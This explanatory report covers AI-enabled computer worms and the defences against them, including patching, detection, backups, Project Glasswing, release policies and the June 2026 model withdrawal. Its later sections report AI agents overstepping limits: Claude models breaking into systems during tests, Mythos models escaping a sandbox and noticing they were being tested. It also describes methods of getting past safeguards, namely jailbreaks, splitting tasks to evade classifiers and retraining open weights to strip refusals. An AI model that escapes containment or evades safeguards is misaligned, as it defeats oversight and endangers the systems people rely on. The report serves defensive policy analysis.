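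Once a worm is inside a network, internal barriers can limit how far it spreads. If a company has 10,000 computers on one open network, a single infection can reach them all. If it divides them into 20 equal sections with strict controls between them, the worm has to break through those controls to get beyond the first 500 computers, though it may spread just as fast within each section.

Without effective barriers, NotPetya encrypted virtually all the Windows systems in one group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected every Windows system in an American hospital network. Barriers fail if the same administrator password works on both sides. They are also a nuisance to maintain, because staff and programs constantly need to reach across them.

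### Noticing an attack in time

Halstead and Righetti think security software that watches for unusual behaviour may limit future worms, including those that use a zero-day. They think an attacker would need a more complex worm than WannaCry to get past it.

Quick detection also reduces the number of machines that need a patch. Disconnecting infected machines twice as fast halves the reproduction number, because each has half as long to infect others. If this lowered a worm's reproduction number from four to two, the share of machines that have to be immune would fall from 75 to 50 per cent.

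People are usually too slow to contain a fast worm. Staff at Ukraine's post office tried to shut down its systems after they discovered NotPetya, but the worm still infected 70 per cent of the computers. Software therefore has to contain worms automatically, but a false alarm could take a hospital's computers offline. The security software also needs such deep access to each computer that a fault in it can crash millions of machines, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did.

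Many organisations lack good detection, as the unnoticed break-ins by Claude models showed. Those intrusions were quiet, which made them harder to spot than a fast worm, but an adaptive worm may look more like them.

### Backups and rebuilding

If other defences fail, the victim can restore its files from a backup. The backup has to be offline, or on a system that malware can't alter, because a worm with administrator rights will often reach any backup connected to the network.

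A blackout protected a Maersk server in Ghana from NotPetya. The server was a *domain controller*, which records the accounts on a network and what each one may do. Without that record, a company may have its files and still be unable to let anyone log in. Companies can protect against this by keeping disconnected copies of both the record and their documents.

Organisations that restore from an offline copy lose anything created since it was made, and a backup that staff have never tried to restore may not work.

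Most of the cost comes from business lost while companies rebuild. In the mildest of the Bashe scenarios, lost business makes up $50 billion of the $59 billion in direct losses, according to Halstead and Righetti's breakdown. Cleaning up machines costs $8 billion and ransoms $1 billion. Assuming that losses rise evenly with each day of disruption, halving every company's recovery time would cut lost business to about $25 billion. The $26 billion in losses passed on to other firms should roughly halve too. The total would drop from $85 billion to about $47 billion, even with the same number of infections. This is the best argument for Johansmeyer's advice to invest in recovery.

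### What happened to the flaws AI found in 2026

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they can fix their software before attackers get similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that the project's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

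Partners mostly fix their own software without publishing figures, so outsiders can measure only the open-source work. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. The company had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and maintainers had released patches for 629, about 12 per cent of those reported. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 patched out of 1,596 reported on 22 May.

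The share of reported flaws that have been patched has doubled but is still low. In May, Anthropic pointed out that most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual period before a flaw becomes public. More than five months later, that no longer explains why many of the older flaws remain unpatched. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have patched fewer than 40 per cent of those flaws.

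VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, gave a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the vulnerability report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how many flaws now have a patch, but neither figure measures how many users have installed one.

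Some of the unpatched reports don't need a patch. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, usually without an outside check. The maintainer of the program curl examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that verifies every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it has reported.

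Companies also repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair open-source code, because they don't have to wait for a volunteer. Customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. More funding could narrow the gap. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants from AI and software companies to help open-source maintainers handle the reports, and Red Hat and IBM have announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers. Aldasoro and colleagues think firms will otherwise spend too little on fixing shared code, since much of the benefit goes to others.

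In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the shortage of patches so odd that he suspected "something fishy about the data". But the totals matter less for worms than they seem to, because they include flaws of every kind. A worm needs a flaw that is very useful to an attacker, in software that runs on millions of machines. The totals also leave out the fixes that companies make to their own products, which include much of that software.

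VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger is overstated. It could equally mean that the patches came in time, or that some attacks went unnoticed.

Anthropic has marked about 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in its ledger as duplicates. This may be the most useful number for the longer term, though VulnCheck treats it as a failure. Some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeated finds, but VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait. If searchers tend to find the same flaws, each patch removes one that an attacker would probably have found, but a report that waits for months may describe one that an attacker already has.

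### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether attack or defence is easier. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One argument for attackers is that they choose when to strike, and one for defenders is that they design the networks and can monitor them. Lohn found no single answer for AI, and one would be of little use because a bank and a rural hospital face very different odds.

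AI helps both worm developers and defenders find software flaws. It also helps attackers write exploits and vendors write patches, but it does much less to get patches installed, which depends on people and their employers. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a more capable model would raise the risk for two weeks to three months, while users catch up.

Defenders should gain later, as programs that vendors have checked with AI gradually replace the old ones. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti expect the benefits to begin six to 12 months after the AI tools appear. Anthropic also predicts a risky interim followed by much safer software. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, likewise warned of near-term risk in its April 2026 guidance, saying that attackers gain disproportionately and that current patching routines "were not built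 for this environment" (reported in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026).

There are good reasons to doubt that the dangerous period will be so short. It begins again whenever a better model appears, and Anthropic alone announced Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within months of Mythos Preview. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, one dangerous period could follow another without a break. Lohn also expects AI to increase the amount and complexity of software that needs defending, and AI coding assistants can introduce new flaws. Old equipment, such as hospital scanners, will miss most of the improvement because owners keep it for years.

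The balance also doesn't determine how many attacks happen. Halstead and Righetti give the example of leading states, which can already build worms but rarely want to release one. AI might make attacking easier for these states without making them more willing to do it. If it also helped their targets fix flaws, the risk from these states would fall. The dangerous period is mainly a concern because of people who would attack now if they could.

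People can also partly control how long the period lasts. Automatic updates, and maintainers with time to write patches, would shorten it more reliably than better tools for finding flaws.

### Defences against an adaptive worm

One patch makes a machine immune to a worm like WannaCry, but an adaptive worm can try another method of attack. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, made this point in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, a Live Science article about the worm that Guan and colleagues built.

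The immunity threshold is harder to reach when a worm can exploit several weaknesses. Suppose a computer could have five such weaknesses, and its owner has an 80 per cent chance of having fixed each one. If the fixes are independent, the chance that all five have been fixed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If each infected machine would otherwise infect four others, three-quarters of machines must be immune to stop the spread, which would require about a 95 per cent chance of fixing each weakness. In practice, careful owners tend to fix everything and careless ones very little, so the worm would probably be confined to fewer organisations but spread widely inside them.

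Detection looks more promising because Guan's worm spread slowly. Its pace implies that each infected machine infected another roughly every two days. In the spread model, disconnecting machines within about two days of infection would have stopped it, whereas stopping WannaCry would have required disconnecting them in less than two hours. A more capable AI model would probably leave defenders less time.

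Even basic monitoring could also have flagged some of the worm's activity, because it scanned the network and repeatedly tried to break in, according to Michael Agee, who teaches information technology and had no part in the study, in comments to Live Science. The machines on the test network had no active defences. On smaller devices, the worm relied on infected machines with graphics processors to run its AI model, so isolating those few machines would probably have stopped it on the other devices.

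Ordinary precautions still help because the worm used known weaknesses. Prompt patching and strong passwords remove some of these weaknesses, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, makes a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic recommends such measures because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

Backups work as well against an adaptive worm as against a conventional one, since they don't depend on how the worm got in. Reconnecting the restored machines is riskier. After WannaCry, a company could install Microsoft's patch and be confident the same worm would not return. After an adaptive worm, the company would have to close every weakness the worm might use, or keep the restored machines isolated until it was sure no infected ones were left.

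## Limits on who can use AI models with strong hacking skills

Patches, barriers inside networks and backups limit the harm a worm does once somebody has released it. AI companies can also try to stop people from building one by limiting who can use their most capable models and for what. But defenders need the same skills as attackers, so a limit that keeps a model from a criminal may also keep it from a hospital's security team.

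### Three ways to release a model

Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents to suppose that AI could help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits. The respondents then judged how the risk from worms would differ under three release policies.

The survey's main estimates assume the most permissive policy, in which the company publishes the model's *weights* (the parameters that determine how it behaves) without safeguards. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it privately.

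Under a closed policy, the model stays on the company's servers, and the company trains it to refuse requests to find flaws or write exploits. Five testers working full-time for a week can't find a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past these safeguards on a wide range of topics, but ten testers can find one in two months. The company aims to fix any new universal jailbreak within two weeks. Its security would probably stop an individual hacker who made a moderate effort to steal the model's weights.

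Under a head-start policy, the public gets a version of the model with safeguards, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security testers get a version that refuses no requests. After four months, the developer publishes the model's weights.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought a worm costing more than $10 billion would be less likely under either restriction than under open release. Individual forecasters disagreed widely about how much less likely, and some expected little effect.

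Respondents expected the closed policy to stop mainly hobbyists and lone professionals, because more skilled attackers could get past the safeguards. Many worried that such attackers would steal the model's weights, remove the safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service. A company can look for suspicious patterns of use, but respondents thought it would still struggle to tell a criminal from a security researcher.

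Safeguards that stop only less skilled attackers would still help a lot against worms, since individuals are the people most willing to release one. Criminal gangs can get round such safeguards. This matters little if gangs rarely want to release a worm, as Halstead and Righetti think, but if the superforecasters are right that some gang almost certainly would, much of the danger would remain.

The survey probably overstated how well the closed policy would work in practice. Respondents had to assume that no open-weight model was better than the best available in August 2024, so attackers who failed to get past the safeguards had no stronger open model to switch to. But Halstead and Righetti themselves say that open models in 2025 were only about six months behind the best closed ones.

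Respondents often doubted that a four-month head start was long enough, since defenders have many systems to protect and would struggle to decide which flaws to fix first. Some added that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit. The 2017 NotPetya attack supports their doubts, since it still hit many victims 15 weeks after Microsoft's patch, although it also used stolen passwords. With a new AI model, defenders would have to do more in four months, because they would need to find the flaws and write the patches as well as install them.

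### Project Glasswing

Anthropic came closest to the head-start policy with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. They included Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Project Glasswing thus includes far more organisations than the seven in GovAI's scenario, and Anthropic did not promise to publish the weights at the end.

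Most of the first partners found hundreds of serious flaws each in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

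For worms, the choice of partners matters more than the number of flaws. A small number of vendors make most of the software that runs on more than 10 million machines, and three of the largest were among the first partners. A few well-chosen partners can therefore remove many of the flaws that an elite exploit would need. They can do much less about the weak passwords and old software that an adaptive worm could use in thousands of badly maintained networks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* sets out a plan to reach some of those networks by building models with strong hacking skills into the security products that hospitals and utilities already run.

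In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, it released a model of that class to the public.

### Fable for the public, Mythos by application

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that one particularly important safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer for signs of a cyberattack. If a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it instead.

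An honest programmer and an attacker may both ask whether a piece of code has flaws, so Anthropic's classifiers can't block only the attackers. The company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them should get only harmless help. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an association of leading AI companies, attackers can defeat some classifiers by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Splitting the task may be harder for unskilled attackers, the people the safeguards are mainly meant to stop, because it requires some idea of how to write an exploit.

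Anthropic replaced these models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In early testing it blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the requests no longer blocked had been false alarms, but the number of blocks alone can't confirm this.

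Organisations that need the blocked skills can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's business customers can also use it without applying, through a tool that scans their code. Offering a model through a tool built for one defensive job may be a good compromise, because people get its help finding flaws without unrestricted access to it.

The Frontier Model Forum describes similar schemes at other companies, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, that let qualifying defenders use capabilities ordinary users can't. It warns that applicants can fake their credentials or change jobs, and that people inside a legitimate organisation can abuse its access. Small organisations may also lack the staff to meet strict requirements, so vetting can exclude defenders who badly need help.

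### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June a US executive order created a voluntary government review of the most capable models. Companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before their trusted partners get it, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, and the order bars the government from turning the review into compulsory licensing.

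Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newly launched models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. The bypass therefore seems not to have given anyone a new ability, although Anthropic stood to benefit from that result.

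In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear legal process. It objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

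Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

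The withdrawal was possible because the models were closed. Nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, an open model that had passed the same test. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners for at least two weeks, though they could still use Anthropic's older models. It did not affect attackers' access to open models.

OpenAI faced similar pressure. It agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's review is voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished its rules in August but didn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much hacking skill would lead it to hold a model back.

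### What companies count as dangerous

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which model abilities would make them add safeguards or delay a release. The table summarises the cyber thresholds of the Frontier Model Forum's members as of January 2026.

| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate exploits for them |
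| Anthropic | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network by itself, or exploits critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them |
| Microsoft | Gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks |
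| OpenAI | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks ("high"), or writes zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human help ("critical") |

OpenAI was still using its threshold in August, when it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. Anthropic's entry is probably out of date, since the new version of its policy, issued in 2026, reportedly has no cyber threshold. Halstead and Righetti also list OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not Anthropic, as companies that have committed to mitigating catastrophic cyber risks.

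Yet Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, so a company can evidently be cautious without a formal threshold. But outsiders can't hold a company to a limit it never wrote down, and without a written limit, a company under commercial pressure could more easily decide differently next time.

The Forum advises companies to work out step by step how a model could lead to harm, using past attacks such as NotPetya as a guide, and then to test the model on the steps where attackers most need help. It recommends deciding which models need scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them, and then comparing each of those with an existing model. No single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so companies should weigh several kinds of evidence.

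The Forum admits that words such as "significant" leave much to a company's judgment. GovAI's condition for worms is much more exact because it specifies the hackers' skill, the share who succeed, the type of exploit and the time they get. A company could test for it by comparing hackers who have the model with hackers who don't. But the test would be slow, and a three-month trial that started when Fable 5 came out in June would have finished only two months before Fable 5.2 replaced it.

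The Forum also leaves open whether thresholds should focus on one attacker who gains a great deal or on many novices who each gain a little. For worms, the novices deserve more attention than they get, because thousands might try and only one has to succeed.

### Whether to publish the weights

The main argument for open models is that any defender with suitable computers can use them, including hospitals, small firms and volunteer programmers, while vetted access reaches a limited number of organisations. Outside researchers can also study an open model and find weaknesses in its safeguards, which helps developers make later models safer. Computer security has a tradition of such sharing. Defenders publish tools such as Metasploit that attackers can use too, and people who find a flaw usually tell the vendor first and the public a few months later.

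Secrecy has also failed before, when the NSA's EternalBlue exploit leaked after the agency had kept it for at least five years. The Obama administration had changed the government's rules three years before the leak to favour telling vendors about flaws. Microsoft criticised the NSA for not reporting the flaw sooner.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Halstead and Righetti describe how a user can retrain a model on a few examples of it answering dangerous questions, so that it stops refusing them. Users can also recover knowledge that the developer tried to delete, or train the model on their own data. Someone might do this only to make a model more useful, then share the altered version online, where a worm's author could find it. If a developer discovers a weakness in an open model's safeguards, it can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one.

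The 2017 leak supports both sides, because secrecy left the flaw unpatched for years and publication led to two destructive worms. A longer gap between telling Microsoft and telling everyone else would probably have helped most. That favours giving defenders a head start, but suggests the head start should last until most owners have installed the patches.

CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes deciding case by case whether to publish a model's weights, with developers publishing those of more capable models only when they can demonstrate that it is safe. This seems hard to demonstrate for a model that writes elite exploits, because users with the weights could remove any safeguards. The strongest evidence would be that defenders had already fixed most of the flaws the model could find.

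### How long limits last

Limits on closed models stop mattering once attackers can get an equally capable open model. For this reason, Halstead and Righetti advise companies to consider only the first six to 12 months of harm when they set thresholds for misuse. They cite a 2025 estimate that open models were six months behind closed ones.

They also point out that each year, software advances make training two to six times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computing power. Together these would cut the cost of training a model of given ability by a factor of roughly three to 17 in a year. Laws that cover only models trained with a very large amount of computing power would therefore soon miss some equally capable models.

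In late 2026 the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. The gap may be wider for hacking, because Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend on tests of hacking skill. If open models follow that trend six months behind, they would match Mythos Preview in May 2027, about 13 months after its announcement. If they are six months behind Mythos Preview itself, they would have matched it in October 2026. Kimi's success in the Amazon test doesn't show which date is more likely, since every model Anthropic tried passed.

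Closed companies can also affect how long open models take to catch up. Other developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, so a public release may shorten the delay even if the company never publishes the weights. Anthropic is trying to stop people from distilling its Claude models.

A delay of six to 12 months is still longer than the head start in GovAI's survey, and it could recur with each new closed model. If open models stay six months behind, defenders can use each closed model to look for flaws six months before attackers get an open model of the same ability. Defenders would lose this advantage if attackers stole the closed model's weights, and it would help little if system owners did not install the patches in time.

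### Limits on an AI system acting alone

Vetting users does not stop an agent that attacks without anybody asking it to. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, but it was the model behind the worst break-ins during tests. The testers were not criminals and had a good reason to use a model that would carry out attacks.

Classifiers could help if companies applied them to an agent's actions as well as to users' requests, because an exploit looks much the same whether a user asked for it or the agent decided to write it. But an agent has to write exploits in a hacking exercise, so testers would have to turn off some of the blocks when the agent was most likely to attack something. They would then depend on isolating the test properly and on people or software monitoring the agent.

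Protecting a model's weights keeps criminals from stealing it and makes it harder for an agent to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June, but not a copy that runs elsewhere.

Testing before release can also cover both dangers if testers check whether a model breaks rules when it has the chance, as well as whether it can hack. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude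 models to express suspicion that it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.
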